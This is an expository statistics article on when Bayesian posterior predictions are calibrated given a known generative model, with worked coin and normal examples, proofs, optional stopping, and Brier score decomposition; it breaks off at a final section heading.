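# Calibration of Bayesian posterior predictions when the generative model is known

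## What is a calibrated probability, and what does knowing the generative model add?

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, on 80 percent of the days with an 80 percent forecast, and so on. Bayesian statistics is one way to get such probabilities. It starts with a probability distribution for an unknown quantity and revises it using data. Whether the revised probabilities are calibrated depends on the assumptions behind them, and for most real data nobody can be sure that those assumptions are true. In some problems, though, they are known to be true because somebody built the process that produces the data. Statisticians use such problems to test their software.

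### Events and intervals

The usual definition comes from weather forecasting. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), A. P. Dawid imagines a very long run of forecasts. He collects the days on which the stated probability of rain was close to some value ω and finds the proportion p of those days on which it rained. Plotting p against ω gives the forecaster's empirical calibration curve, and the forecaster is well calibrated if the curve is the diagonal, p = ω. The definition does not require the days in a group to be alike or to be trials of the same experiment, so a 30 percent day in April is counted together with a 30 percent day in November.

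Over a finite run, the observed frequency only approximately matches the forecast probability. Bob Carpenter notes in the blog post *Bayesian Posteriors are Calibrated by Definition* that if the forecasts are calibrated and independent, the number of wet days among N days with a 20 percent forecast follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.2. Among 100 such days, the expected number of wet days is 20 with a standard deviation of 4, so 26 wet days would be weak evidence against the forecaster. Among 1,000 days, the standard deviation is about 13, so 260 wet days would be strong evidence.

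Calibration also applies to predictions of quantities, with intervals in place of events. One of Dawid's examples is a forecast that gives 75 percent probability to a maximum temperature in Denver between 63 and 67 °F. Such intervals are calibrated if 75 percent of them contain the temperature that occurs. The University of British Columbia's course notes *Bayesian calibration* treat over-conservative intervals, which contain the truth too often, as tolerable, and anti-conservative intervals, which contain it too rarely, as the bad kind of failure. Calibration requires stated and actual coverage to agree at more than one level. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026), for instance, compares them at 20 levels between 0.5 and 99.5 percent.

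### The parts of a generative model

Write θ for the unknown quantity and y for the data. A generative model is a recipe with two steps: draw θ, then draw y in a way that depends on θ. The distribution used for drawing θ is the prior, p(θ). The distribution used for drawing y is the data model, p(y | θ), where the bar means "given". Multiplying them gives the joint distribution,

p(θ, y) = p(θ) p(y | θ),

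which describes how often the recipe produces each pair of unknown and data.

An analyst sees y and wants θ. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data:

p(θ | y) = p(θ) p(y | θ) / p(y), with p(y) = ∫ p(θ) p(y | θ) dθ.

The divisor p(y), which statisticians call the prior predictive distribution, is how often the recipe produces y across all the values of θ it draws. If we run the recipe an enormous number of times and keep only the runs whose data match the observed data exactly, the distribution of θ in those runs is the posterior.

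Often the question is about a future outcome ỹ and not about θ itself. The posterior predictive distribution answers it by taking the probability of ỹ under each θ and averaging, with more weight on the values of θ that the data favour:

p(ỹ | y) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ.

(This form assumes that the future outcome depends on the past data only through θ, as it does in both examples below.)

A 90 percent credible interval contains 90 percent of the posterior probability, usually with 5 percent left on each side. A 90 percent confidence interval comes from a rule whose intervals contain θ for at least 90 percent of data sets at every fixed value of θ. Its definition does not involve a prior.

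### A coin and a measurement

Suppose a random number generator picks a coin's chance of heads, θ, uniformly between 0 and 1. A forecaster sees the coin land heads twice and has to give a probability of heads on the third flip. The probability of two heads given θ is θ². Because the prior is uniform, the posterior is proportional to θ², and normalizing it gives 3θ². The probability of a third head is the average of θ under that posterior, ∫₀¹ θ · 3θ² dθ = 3/4. The same steps for r heads in n flips give (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

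| Heads in two flips | Share of all runs | Posterior density of θ | Probability of heads on the third flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 3(1 − θ)² | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6θ(1 − θ) | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 3θ² | 3/4 |

Suppose a continuous quantity θ comes from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and y is one measurement of θ with normal error of variance 1. The prior times the data model is proportional to exp(−θ²/2 − (y − θ)²/2). Completing the square in θ turns this into exp(−(θ − y/2)²) times a factor without θ, so the posterior is N(y/2, 1/2). Its mean is halfway between the measurement and the prior mean because the two carry equal weight. Its standard deviation is 0.707, and 90 percent of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so the 90 percent credible interval is y/2 ± 1.163. A measurement of 1 gives the interval from −0.66 to 1.66.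 The standard 90 percent confidence interval, y ± 1.645, is wider and is centred on y.

A second measurement ỹ of the same θ has posterior predictive distribution N(y/2, 3/2). Uncertainty about θ contributes 1/2 to the variance, and the new measurement error contributes 1. A forecaster who didn't average over θ, but treated y/2 as the true value of θ and predicted from N(y/2, 1), would state 90 percent intervals that contained the second measurement only about 82 percent of the time.

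### When is the model known?

A generative model is known when someone can state both the prior and the data model exactly, and θ and y come from them. Simulation is the clearest case, since the programmer writes both distributions into the code. A synthetic benchmark is a set of simulated pairs in which each θ is recorded as the answer. Games of chance come close, at least if the shuffle is fair. Someone who draws a coin from a bag of eight fair coins and two double-headed ones can get the prior by counting the coins.

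The generative model is not fully known even for a coin from a stranger's pocket. Few people would dispute the data model, in which flips are independent and the chance of heads never changes, but a uniform prior would be a guess, and probably a poor one, about the coins in people's pockets. With scientific data, the data model is usually in doubt as well. Carpenter remarks that an analyst may choose logistic regression merely because the outcomes are yes/no, without believing its equation. *Calibrating approximate Bayesian credible intervals of gravitational-wave parameters* (2023) points out that credible intervals are sure to reach their stated coverage only if the data follow the assumed generative model. An analyst who uses a faster, less accurate model of the waveform loses that guarantee, even if the underlying physical theory is good.

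The probabilities stated by Dawid's forecaster are degrees of belief. Dawid proves that a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, must expect to be well calibrated, but the forecasts may still be miscalibrated against the actual weather. When the generative model is known, so that the prior and data model in Bayes' rule are the distributions that produce θ and y, degrees of belief match long-run frequencies. Bayesian inference is then "calibrated by construction", according to the chapter *Simulation-Based Calibration* in the user's guide to Stan, a widely used language for Bayesian models.

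### What is repeated?

The phrase "90 percent of the time" is incomplete unless we specify what varies from one time to the next. The three natural choices are to redraw everything, to hold θ fixed and redraw the data, or to hold the data fixed and let θ vary.

The British Columbia notes define calibration through repeated simulation: draw a true θ from the prior and a data set from that θ, compute the credible interval, record whether it contains the true value, and take the limit of the success rate over many rounds. Something similar happens in practice when many people use one program on unrelated problems. James Berger (2023) argues in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism* that even a Bayesian should object to a program that reports 90 percent confidence on average while its intervals contain the truth 70 percent of the time. Berger's standard is more general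 than calibration averaged over a prior, because the values of θ need not come from a common prior.

In the textbook account of a confidence interval, θ stays fixed and only the data are redrawn. Berger calls this procedural frequentism and describes the repetitions as imaginary, because in practice nobody measures the same unknown repeatedly just to see how often the interval contains it.

If the data stay fixed, θ varies over the values that could have produced them. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) represents parameter and data as the two directions of a plane. Frequentist inference looks at how data vary for one parameter value, and Bayesian inference looks at how the parameter varies for one data set. The prior puts a probability distribution on the whole plane.

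The choice changes the answer. Take the forecast of 3/4 that follows two heads:

- Redraw the coin and all its flips many times, and keep the runs in which the forecast was 3/4. The third flip is heads in 75 percent of them.
- Hold θ at 0.9 and redraw only the flips. The third flip is heads in 90 percent of the runs with a forecast of 3/4, and also in 90 percent of the rare runs with a forecast of 1/4.
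- Hold the data at two heads, draw θ from the posterior 3θ², and flip once more. The result is heads 75 percent of the time.

In the normal example, too, the interval y/2 ± 1.163 contains θ 90 percent of the time if both θ and y are drawn anew in each round, or if y stays fixed and θ is drawn from its posterior. If θ stays fixed and only y is redrawn, the frequency depends on the value of θ.

A single trial is weak evidence of whether a program computes the posterior correctly. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the same normal model. The true value is 0, and the measurement happens to be unusually high, at 2.1. The correct posterior has mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, so the truth lies about one and a half standard deviations from the centre. (The paper prints the standard deviation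 as 0.5, which would put the truth more than two standard deviations away.) Suppose a bug sets both variances to 10. The posterior mean is still 1.05, but the standard deviation rises to 2.24, so the truth lies within half a standard deviation of the centre and the faulty program looks better than the correct one on this trial.

One can also mix the schemes by accident. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure that starts from observed data y, draws θ from the posterior, simulates fresh data from that θ, and then computes a new posterior from the fresh data with the original prior. The resulting intervals are not calibrated, even though every computation is exact. For the normal example, the paper's formula implies that the new posterior's 90 percent intervals contain θ about 94 percent of the time when y = 0 and about 75 percent when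 y = 3. This happens because θ is drawn from N(y/2, 1/2), but the new posterior is computed with the prior N(0, 1). Using the first posterior as the prior in that computation restores calibration.

### Why the answer is 0.75 and not 0.9

Suppose the generator drew θ = 0.9 and the coin has landed heads twice. The correct posterior prediction for the third flip is 0.75. Many people at first think this must be an error because the coin's real chance of heads is 0.9.

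Consider 12,000 coins, each with its own θ from the generator. About 4,000 of them will show two heads in two flips, and about 3,000 of those will land heads on the third. Some of the 4,000 have a θ near 0.9, but around 500 have a θ below one half and showed two heads by luck. The forecaster can't tell these coins apart from two flips. Answering 0.9 after every pair of heads would be right for the coins whose θ is 0.9 but badly overconfident for the group. With more flips, the forecast can move closer to a coin's own θ. If the coin with θ = 0.9 shows 18 heads in 20 flips, the rule gives 19/22, or 0.86, and with 180 heads in 200 it gives 0.896.

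Somebody who could read θ from the generator's log should say 0.9, and somebody who had seen no flips should say one half. Their forecasts differ only because they have different information. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, Dawid (1985) uses calibration alone to reach the general conclusion that a sequence of outcomes can have correct, objective probabilities, but that these are relative to the information the forecasts take into account.

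## Is the exact posterior always calibrated?

The exact posterior is always calibrated on average over the generative model. If θ comes from the prior, y comes from the data model, and the posterior is computed from those same two distributions without numerical error, then over many runs the stated probabilities match the frequencies. In *Bayesian Posteriors are Calibrated by Definition*, Carpenter recalls the statistician Andrew Gelman confirming that posterior intervals have the right coverage under these conditions. Cai and colleagues, including Gelman, write that such intervals are calibrated "by construction", meaning that they have the right coverage "with respect to the prior". The proofs are short and all use the fact that, among the runs that produce a particular y, θ follows the posterior p(θ | y).

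### Probabilities of events

Let A be an event the forecaster has not observed, such as "θ is positive" or "the third flip is heads", and let q(y) = P(A | y) be its posterior probability given the data y. Different data sets can lead to the same forecast, as with the coin, where heads-tails and tails-heads both give 1/2. We want to show that among all runs with forecast p, A happens in a fraction p of them.

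Suppose first that there are only finitely many possible data sets. Adding up over those with q(y) = p gives

P(A and q(y) = p) = Σ P(y) P(A | y) = Σ P(y) p = p · P(q(y) = p).

Dividing both sides by P(q(y) = p) gives P(A | q(y) = p) = p.

For continuous data the sum becomes an expectation. Write 1_A for the variable that is 1 if A happens and 0 if it does not. By the law of iterated expectation, we can average within each data set first and then across data sets:

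E[1_A | q(y) = p] = E[ E[1_A | y] | q(y) = p ] = E[ q(y) | q(y) = p ] = p.

The middle equality uses the assumption that the model is known. The inner average E[1_A | y] is the true frequency of A among runs with data y, and it equals the stated q(y) only because the forecaster used the right prior and the right data model. The result holds for any sample size, including zero.

We can check this for the coin without using Bayes' rule. A particular sequence of three flips with k heads has probability ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)³⁻ᵏ dθ. This is 1/4 each for HHH and TTT, and 1/12 for each of the other six sequences. Among 12,000 coins, we therefore expect 3,000 to land HHH, 3,000 to land TTT, and 1,000 to land each of the other sequences.

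| Heads in the first two flips | Coins | Coins with heads on the third flip | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 1,000 (TTH) | 1/4 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 2,000 (HTH and THH) | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 3,000 (HHH) | 3/4 |

The three groups are equally large, and the frequencies are the ones that Laplace's rule gives.

### Intervals

Let C(y) be a 90 percent credible interval. By definition it holds 90 percent of the posterior probability for every y, so averaging over y changes nothing:

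P(θ ∈ C(y)) = ∫ P(θ ∈ C(y) | y) p(y) dy = ∫ 0.9 p(y) dy = 0.9.

For the coin, the intervals that leave 5 percent of the posterior on each side run from 0.017 to 0.632 after no heads, from 0.135 to 0.865 after one, and from 0.368 to 0.983 after two. Each contains θ for about 3,600 of the 4,000 coins in its group. An analyst can use the shortest interval instead, and can even choose between the two kinds after seeing y, because the argument applies whenever C(y) holds 90 percent of the posterior for each y.

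Sometimes no interval holds exactly 90 percent of the posterior. If a coin drawn at random from the bag of eight fair coins and two double-headed ones lands heads twice, the posterior probability that it is double-headed is exactly 1/2. An interval for θ, the coin's probability of heads, can then hold 0, 50 or 100 percent of the posterior, but not 90. In such cases, the reported intervals contain θ with a frequency equal to their average posterior probability, which may not be 90 percent.

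### Ranks

Suppose a program also makes L independent draws from the posterior for each simulated y. Given y, the true θ is a draw from the same posterior, so there are L + 1 independent draws from one distribution, and we can't tell from their values which one generated the data. The rank of the true θ, meaning the number of posterior draws below it, is therefore equally likely to be any integer from 0 to L. This holds for every y, so it also holds on average. With 99 posterior draws, each of the 100 possible ranks has probability 1 percent.

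Talts and colleagues prove the result for any single number computed from θ, using a binomial probability. Let u be the posterior probability below the true value. Each draw falls below the true value with chance u, and u is uniform between 0 and 1, so

P(rank = r) = ∫₀¹ (L choose r) uʳ(1 − u)ᴸ⁻ʳ du = 1/(L + 1).

This is the coin calculation again, with u as the chance of heads and the posterior draws as flips. Two draws give ranks 0, 1 and 2 with probability 1/3 each, just as two flips gave 0, 1 and 2 heads.

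Interval coverage follows from the ranks, as Stan's *Bayes is calibrated by construction* explains. The interval between the 5th and 95th smallest of 99 draws contains θ whenever the rank is between 5 and 94, which covers 90 of the 100 possible ranks. If draws can tie with the true value, the ties must be broken at random, and *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) proves that a correct posterior then still gives uniform ranks. Programmers test inference software by checking whether its ranks are uniform.

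### Which runs may we count?

The first proof adds up data sets one by one, so we can leave out any data sets we like and it still works. If B is a collection of data sets, then

P(A | q(y) = p and y in B) = p.

For example, we could keep only the coins that landed tails and then heads. There are 2,000 of them, and 1,000 land heads on the third flip, which matches the forecast of 1/2.

In the normal example, runs with a measurement near 3 mostly had a positive error, and their measurements overstate θ by 1.5 on average. The posterior mean, y/2, already corrects for this bias, so the interval y/2 ± 1.163 contains θ in 90 percent of these runs without any further adjustment for selection.

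The exact posterior also stays calibrated if someone measures a hundred unknowns and reports only the one with the highest measurement. This immunity to selection has puzzled statisticians. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* cites several analyses, including one by Dawid, that trace it to a prior in which the unknowns are independent. If they are not independent, the other 99 measurements contain information about the reported unknown. An exact posterior uses those measurements, and an analyst who leaves them out is not computing the posterior given all the data used to make the selection.

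Calibration fails if we select coins by their θ. All 4,000 coins that landed heads on the first two flips had a forecast of 3/4 for heads on the third. About 80 percent of the 3,500 with θ above one half landed heads on that flip, compared with about 38 percent of the other 500.

A third kind of selection is easy to mistake for the first. Giordano (2026), in *A careful look at a commonly cited case of purported Bayesian p-hacking*, considers an experimenter who repeats an experiment with the same θ and reports only a data set that falls in some chosen region. Suppose a coin's owner keeps flipping it in pairs until a pair comes up heads-heads, then reports only that pair. Nearly every coin will eventually produce such a pair, so the report contains no information about θ, and across coins the next flip is heads half the time. A forecaster who assumes the reported pair was the first two flips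 will give heads a probability of 3/4. Discarding the coins that didn't show two heads on the first attempt would have done no harm, because high values of θ really are more common among the coins that remain.

### Can an experimenter stop when the answer looks good?

Collecting data until the result is convincing also looks like cheating. To see whether it is, take the normal model with repeated measurements: θ comes from N(0, 1), and each measurement is θ plus an independent normal error of variance 1. After n measurements with sum S, the posterior is N(S/(n + 1), 1/(n + 1)), which gives

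P(θ > 0 | y₁, …, yₙ) = Φ(S/√(n + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The experimenter stops as soon as this probability exceeds 0.95, that is, as soon as S exceeds 1.645√(n + 1). A first measurement above 2.33 is enough. If it is lower, the experimenter takes another, and so on without limit.

Zhou and Ji (2021), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, study this rule for drug trials, where θ > 0 means the drug works. They calculate how often a trial of at most 1,000 patients stops and declares success if θ is exactly 0. This happens in 5 percent of trials with a single analysis at the end, 13 percent with five equally spaced analyses, and 39 percent with an analysis after every patient.

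When θ = 0 and there is no limit on the number of patients, the probability that S eventually passes 1.645√(n + 1) is 100 percent. S is then a sum of independent errors, and by the law of the iterated logarithm its highest peaks grow like √(2n log log n). The factor log log n grows extremely slowly but has no upper bound, so the peaks eventually exceed the threshold. Giordano uses the same law for a two-sided version of the rule. However, the expected number of measurements needed to pass the threshold is infinite.

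When θ is drawn from the prior, the stated probabilities are calibrated even though the experimenter chose when to stop.

The posterior does not depend on the stopping rule. The measurements so far determine whether the experimenter stops, whatever θ is. The probability of stopping given those measurements is therefore the same for every θ, and it cancels in Bayes' rule. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) proves this for comparisons of two hypotheses.

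The second step is to treat the whole record at the moment of stopping, including its length, as the data y. The proof for events then applies unchanged. Among the runs that stop, the share with θ > 0 equals the average stated probability, which is above 95 percent. Zhou and Ji prove the corresponding bound for trials, that at most 5 percent of the declared successes are false, regardless of the number and timing of the analyses.

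This result holds even though the rule always fires at θ = 0, because values of θ very close to zero are rare under this prior. Of 10,000 runs with no limit on sampling, about 5,000 have a positive θ, and all of those stop eventually because S grows in proportion to n. If at most 5 percent of the stopped runs are wrong, then at most 263 of the 5,000 runs with a negative θ ever stop. When θ is negative, S drifts downwards while the threshold rises, so a run that has not stopped early will probably never stop. The chance of stopping approaches 100 percent only as θ gets extremely close to zero. Only about 40 runs in 10,000 have a θ between −0.01 and 0, and a θ of exactly 0 has probability zero.

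The same bound also follows from an argument by the statistician Donald Berry, which Zhou and Ji repeat, that the sequence of posterior probabilities is a martingale, meaning that the expected next value always equals the current one. If the probability is 0.94 now, it will on average still be 0.94 after the next measurement. A nonnegative martingale that starts at 0.5 has at most a 0.5/0.95, or 52.6 percent, chance of ever reaching 0.95. This average is over the forecaster's own predictive distribution for the next measurement. If θ is fixed at 0, the measurements come from a different distribution and the bound no longer applies.

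de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, describe a simulation of the calibrated case by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder. The mean of the data was 0 in half of the 40,000 runs and came from N(0, 1) in the other half. Sampling stopped when the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 observations. The stated odds matched the observed ones as well as they had with a fixed sample size.

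Statisticians have disagreed for decades about whether the stopping rule should matter. In a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), Peter Armitage accepts that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule but counts this against them. If someone deliberately sampled until the data were far enough from a hypothesis, he says, then "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". Gelman disagrees in the blog post *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis* (2018), arguing that running an experiment until it reaches significance is not cheating from a Bayesian standpoint.

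In the comments under the post, one commenter fixed the effect at zero in a simulation and found many more errors with optional stopping than without it. Another replied that the bias should disappear if each run drew the effect from the prior. Both are right about the setup they describe. The second setup is the relevant one for a known generative model, because θ is drawn from the prior. But a drug regulator who worries about approving useless drugs has good reason to care about the first.

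The cancellation in Bayes' rule also requires that θ affect the stopping time only through the data. Zhou and Ji give the example of a trial whose organizers schedule an early analysis because another trial of the same drug went well. The other trial is more likely to go well if the drug works, so the timing of the analysis is evidence about θ, and a posterior that ignores it is not the exact posterior.

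### What if the prior is wrong?

All of this assumed that the forecaster's prior was exactly right. In *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, Donald Rubin (2019) recalls his 1984 paper with Paul Rosenbaum, in which they found that stopping rules affect the validity of Bayesian inferences unless the model and the prior are both correct.

A small change to the example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half the drugs do nothing, so θ is exactly 0 in half the runs and comes from N(0, 1) in the rest. The forecaster doesn't know this and uses N(0, 1) throughout. The rule stops only when the stated probability of θ > 0 is above 95 percent. The table combines Zhou and Ji's rates for θ = 0 with the calculation above for the other half.

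| When the experimenter checks | Runs with θ = 0 that stop | Stopped runs in which θ > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after 1,000 measurements | 5% | about 91% |
| After every measurement, up to 1,000 | 39% | about 55% |
| After every measurement, without limit | 100% | about 33% |

The prior is equally wrong in all three rows. With a single check, it makes the forecaster somewhat overconfident, but with unlimited checking, two out of three declared successes are false. A forecaster who knew about the useless drugs would put half the prior probability on θ = 0, as in Rouder's simulation, and would be calibrated under all three schedules.

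Companies that compare two versions of a product often watch the results as they come in. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, simulate an experimenter who uses a flat prior, which treats all effect sizes as equally plausible, and stops when the probability that the new version is better passes 95 percent. When there is no difference between the versions, the experimenter declares the new one better 30 percent of the time. With a flat prior, this rule is mathematically the same as running an ordinary one-sided significance test after every observation and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05.

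The data model can also be wrong. Gelman warns in the comments on the stopping-rules post that effects may drift over time. If the stopping time depends on the data, the analysis is not robust to leaving this drift out of the model.

Carpenter adds a more general caveat to the "by definition" claim. In practice, Carpenter writes, we "almost never believe we have the true generative process", and even more rarely believe we have the true prior. Carpenter therefore says the theory gives "only cold comfort" and recommends checking predictions against data not used to fit the model.

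### Single cases and approximate posteriors

Even with the right model, calibration is a property of a group of runs, so we can't use it to determine whether one particular interval contains θ. It also doesn't determine the success rate at any particular θ, which can be far from the stated rate. The stopping rule at θ = 0 is an extreme case.

The proofs also require the exact posterior. Suppose a program reports an approximation q̂(y) in place of q(y). Iterated expectation now gives

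P(A | q̂(y) = p) = E[ q(y) | q̂(y) = p ],

and the right-hand side need not be p. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with the normal model by making the posterior standard deviation three times too small on purpose. The nominal 90 percent intervals then contain θ only about 42 percent of the time. They also test a popular fast approximation, automatic differentiation variational inference, on a standard problem about test-coaching programmes in eight schools. Its intervals for the average effect have to be about two and a half times as wide to reach their stated coverage.

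An approximate posterior is also calibrated if the errors in its forecast q̂ average to zero across the data sets that receive the same forecast, even if q̂ is wrong for every one of them.

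## Can a prediction be calibrated and still be wrong?

Yes. Even a forecaster who ignores all the data can be perfectly calibrated, so calibration does not imply exactness.

### Three forecasters of one coin

Three hypothetical forecasters predict the third flip from the generator that picks θ uniformly and flips the coin. The constant forecaster always gives heads a probability of 1/2. The two-flip forecaster sees the first two flips and uses Laplace's rule, which gives 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The informed forecaster reads θ from the generator's log and gives it as the probability of heads.

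All three are calibrated. Half of all third flips land heads, the two-flip forecaster's numbers match the frequencies as shown above, and coins with θ = 0.9 land heads 90 percent of the time. To tell the forecasters apart we need a different measure, such as the Brier score: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Lower is better. If heads has probability p and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

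p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging this over the coins gives each forecaster's expected score.

| Forecaster | Calculation | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/2 · 1/2 | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| Two-flip | (3/16 + 1/4 + 3/16)/3 | 5/24 ≈ 0.208 |
| Informed | ∫₀¹ θ(1 − θ) dθ | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |

A forecaster who has seen n flips and uses Laplace's rule has an expected score of 1/6 + 1/(6(n + 2)). This falls to 0.222 after one flip and 0.174 after twenty. No forecaster can have an expected score below 1/6 without predicting the flip itself.

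The constant forecaster gives the exact posterior predictive probability for someone who has seen no flips. For someone who has seen two flips, the same forecast is still calibrated but is wrong for two thirds of the coins.

### Calibration and sharpness

The Brier score has two parts. Put all cases with the same forecast q̂ in one group, and let f be the frequency of the event in that group. Within the group, the outcomes have mean f and variance f(1 − f), so their average squared distance from q̂ is f(1 − f) + (q̂ − f)². Averaging over the groups gives

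Brier score = E[(q̂ − f)²] + E[f(1 − f)].

The first term measures calibration and is zero if every stated probability matches its frequency. The second, the refinement score, is low if the forecaster has separated cases where the event is likely from those where it is unlikely. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes forecasting as sorting cases into bins, which affects refinement, and then labelling the bins, which affects calibration.

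A forecaster who sees two flips might predict the next one using the observed share of heads, which is 0, 1/2 or 1. The true frequencies in these cases are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The calibration term is therefore (1/16 + 0 + 1/16)/3 = 1/24, and the refinement term is 5/24, the same as for the two-flip forecaster. The total is 1/4, so the miscalibration cancels everything gained from looking at the flips. Changing the forecasts to 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 restores that gain.

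An uncalibrated forecaster can also get a better Brier score than a calibrated one. In an example from Foster and Hart, it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. Forecasts of 75 percent on odd days and 25 percent on even days are badly calibrated, but their Brier score is 1/16. A constant forecast of 50 percent is calibrated but has a worse score of 1/4.

For a calibrated forecaster, f equals q̂, so the whole score is E[q̂(1 − q̂)]. This depends only on the forecasts' sharpness, meaning how close they are to 0 or 1. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) recommends making predictions as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Sharpness has no value without calibration, since anyone can forecast 0 or 1 every time.

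Calibrated prediction intervals can also differ in width, depending on what the forecaster knows. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, each of 10,000 outcomes was drawn from N(μ, 1), with each μ drawn from N(0, 1). A forecaster who knew μ predicted N(μ, 1), and one who ignored it predicted N(0, 2). Their 90 percent intervals contained the outcome 90.0 and 90.7 percent of the time, respectively, but had widths of 3.29 and 4.65. A forecaster who had seen only one earlier draw y from N(μ, 1) would predict N(y/2, 3/2), with 90 percent intervals of width 4.03.

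The split is not special to squared error. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability minimizes the expected penalty, and Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that the score splits into calibration and refinement for proper rules in general. (The logarithmic score leads to excess log loss, a measure of distance from the exact posterior predictive.)

### Reporting the prior as the posterior

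In the normal example, suppose a faulty program ignores the measurement y and always reports the prior, N(0, 1), as the posterior. Its 90 percent interval is −1.645 to 1.645. Since θ is drawn from N(0, 1), the interval contains θ in 90 percent of runs, but it is 41 percent wider than the exact posterior's interval.

The program always gives the event θ > 0 a probability of 50 percent, which is correct over all runs. Among the runs with y > 0, however, θ is positive 75 percent of the time. On a plot with θ on the horizontal axis and the measurement error on the vertical axis, the point for a run is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, because the two are independent standard normals. Their sum, y, is positive in directions from −45 to 135 degrees, a range of 180 degrees. Within that range, θ is positive from −45 to 90 degrees, which is 135 of the 180 degrees, or 75 percent.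 By symmetry, θ is positive in 25 percent of the runs with y < 0.

The cancellation holds across the whole distribution. Let u be the share of the prior below the true θ. For a given θ, y is positive with probability Φ(θ), which equals u. The density of u is therefore 2u among runs with y > 0 and 2(1 − u) among runs with y < 0. The two groups are equally common, so the density over all runs is the average of the two, which is 1 for every u, and u is uniformly distributed.

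| Runs | Stated probability of θ > 0 | Frequency of θ > 0 | θ in the lowest tenth of the prior | θ in the highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y > 0 | 50% | 75% | 1% | 19% |
| y < 0 | 50% | 25% | 19% | 1% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |

Splitting the runs by the sign of y does not reveal every error. The program's 90 percent interval still contains θ in exactly 90 percent of the runs with y > 0, although θ is above the interval in nearly all the misses. Coverage does change with the size of y, from 98 percent when y = 0 to only 58 percent when y = 3.

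*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* reports a simulation of the same fault with two correlated unknowns and three measurements. The ranks of the true values were uniform overall but strongly skewed, in opposite directions, for data sets with high and low averages. The paper also proves that the fault need not be total. A program that drops some data points, or rounds them all to integers, can compute the exact posterior for the reduced data and stay calibrated. (Some tests can detect ignored data by using the data as well as θ.)

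A program that ignores data still gives the right answer for someone with less information, but some other calibrated predictions are right for nobody. Gneiting and colleagues describe an "unfocused" forecaster who knows μ but tosses a coin to choose τ = 1 or τ = −1, then forecasts an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1). Both possible forecasts are wrong, but their errors to the left and right cancel, so the intervals contain the outcome at exactly their stated rates.

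The forecast that mixes N(1, 1) and N(2, 1) equally can arise from μ = 1 with an upward shift or from μ = 2 with a downward shift. Values of μ near 1 are about 4.5 times as common as values near 2, so the outcome comes from N(1, 1) in about 82 percent of such cases, rather than the 50 percent that the forecast implies. This forecaster therefore fails a stricter standard called auto-calibration, which requires the outcomes that follow a given forecast to have exactly the forecast distribution. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) treats auto-calibration as the strongest standard that uses only forecasts and outcomes. The program that reports the prior meets even this standard, because it always issues the same distribution and θ follows it.

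### What would make a calibrated posterior exact?

The missing ingredient is the data. With q(y) and q̂(y) again as the exact and reported probabilities of an event A, there are three properties to keep apart:

- **Calibrated overall:** among all runs with q̂(y) = p, A happens in a fraction p.
- **Calibrated given every feature of the data:** the same is true within every group of data sets that someone could pick out by looking at y.
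- **Exact:** q̂(y) = q(y) for every y, apart from a set of data sets with total probability zero.

An exact posterior is calibrated given every feature of the data, because the proof for events still works when we keep only the group of data sets that share a feature. This includes calibration overall, since one possible group contains all the data sets. The program that reports the prior is calibrated overall, but not when we group the data sets by the sign of y.

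Calibration given every feature also implies exactness. If it holds, then in any group B of data sets the average reported probability equals the frequency of A, which in turn equals the average of q(y). Therefore

E[q̂(y) − q(y) | y in B] = 0

for every B with positive probability. Now choose B to be the data sets on which q̂(y) is greater than q(y). The difference is positive everywhere in B, so its average can't be zero unless B has probability zero. The same argument rules out the data sets on which q̂(y) is too low.

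This condition makes the probability of one event exact, but the whole posterior is exact only if the condition holds for every event. Suppose another program reports N(y, 2) in the normal example, where the exact posterior is N(y/2, 1/2). Both distributions give θ > 0 a probability of Φ(y/√2), so the program's probability for the sign of θ is exact for every y. But its intervals have the wrong centre and are twice as wide as they should be, and its 90 percent intervals contain θ in 98 percent of runs.

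In practice nobody can check every group, and checking a few well-chosen groups may not be enough. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give the example of two dry days followed by two wet days, repeated forever. A constant forecast of a 50 percent chance of rain is calibrated overall, and also on the odd days and the even days taken separately. It is not calibrated on the days that follow two dry ones, which are all wet.

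### Calibration without any knowledge

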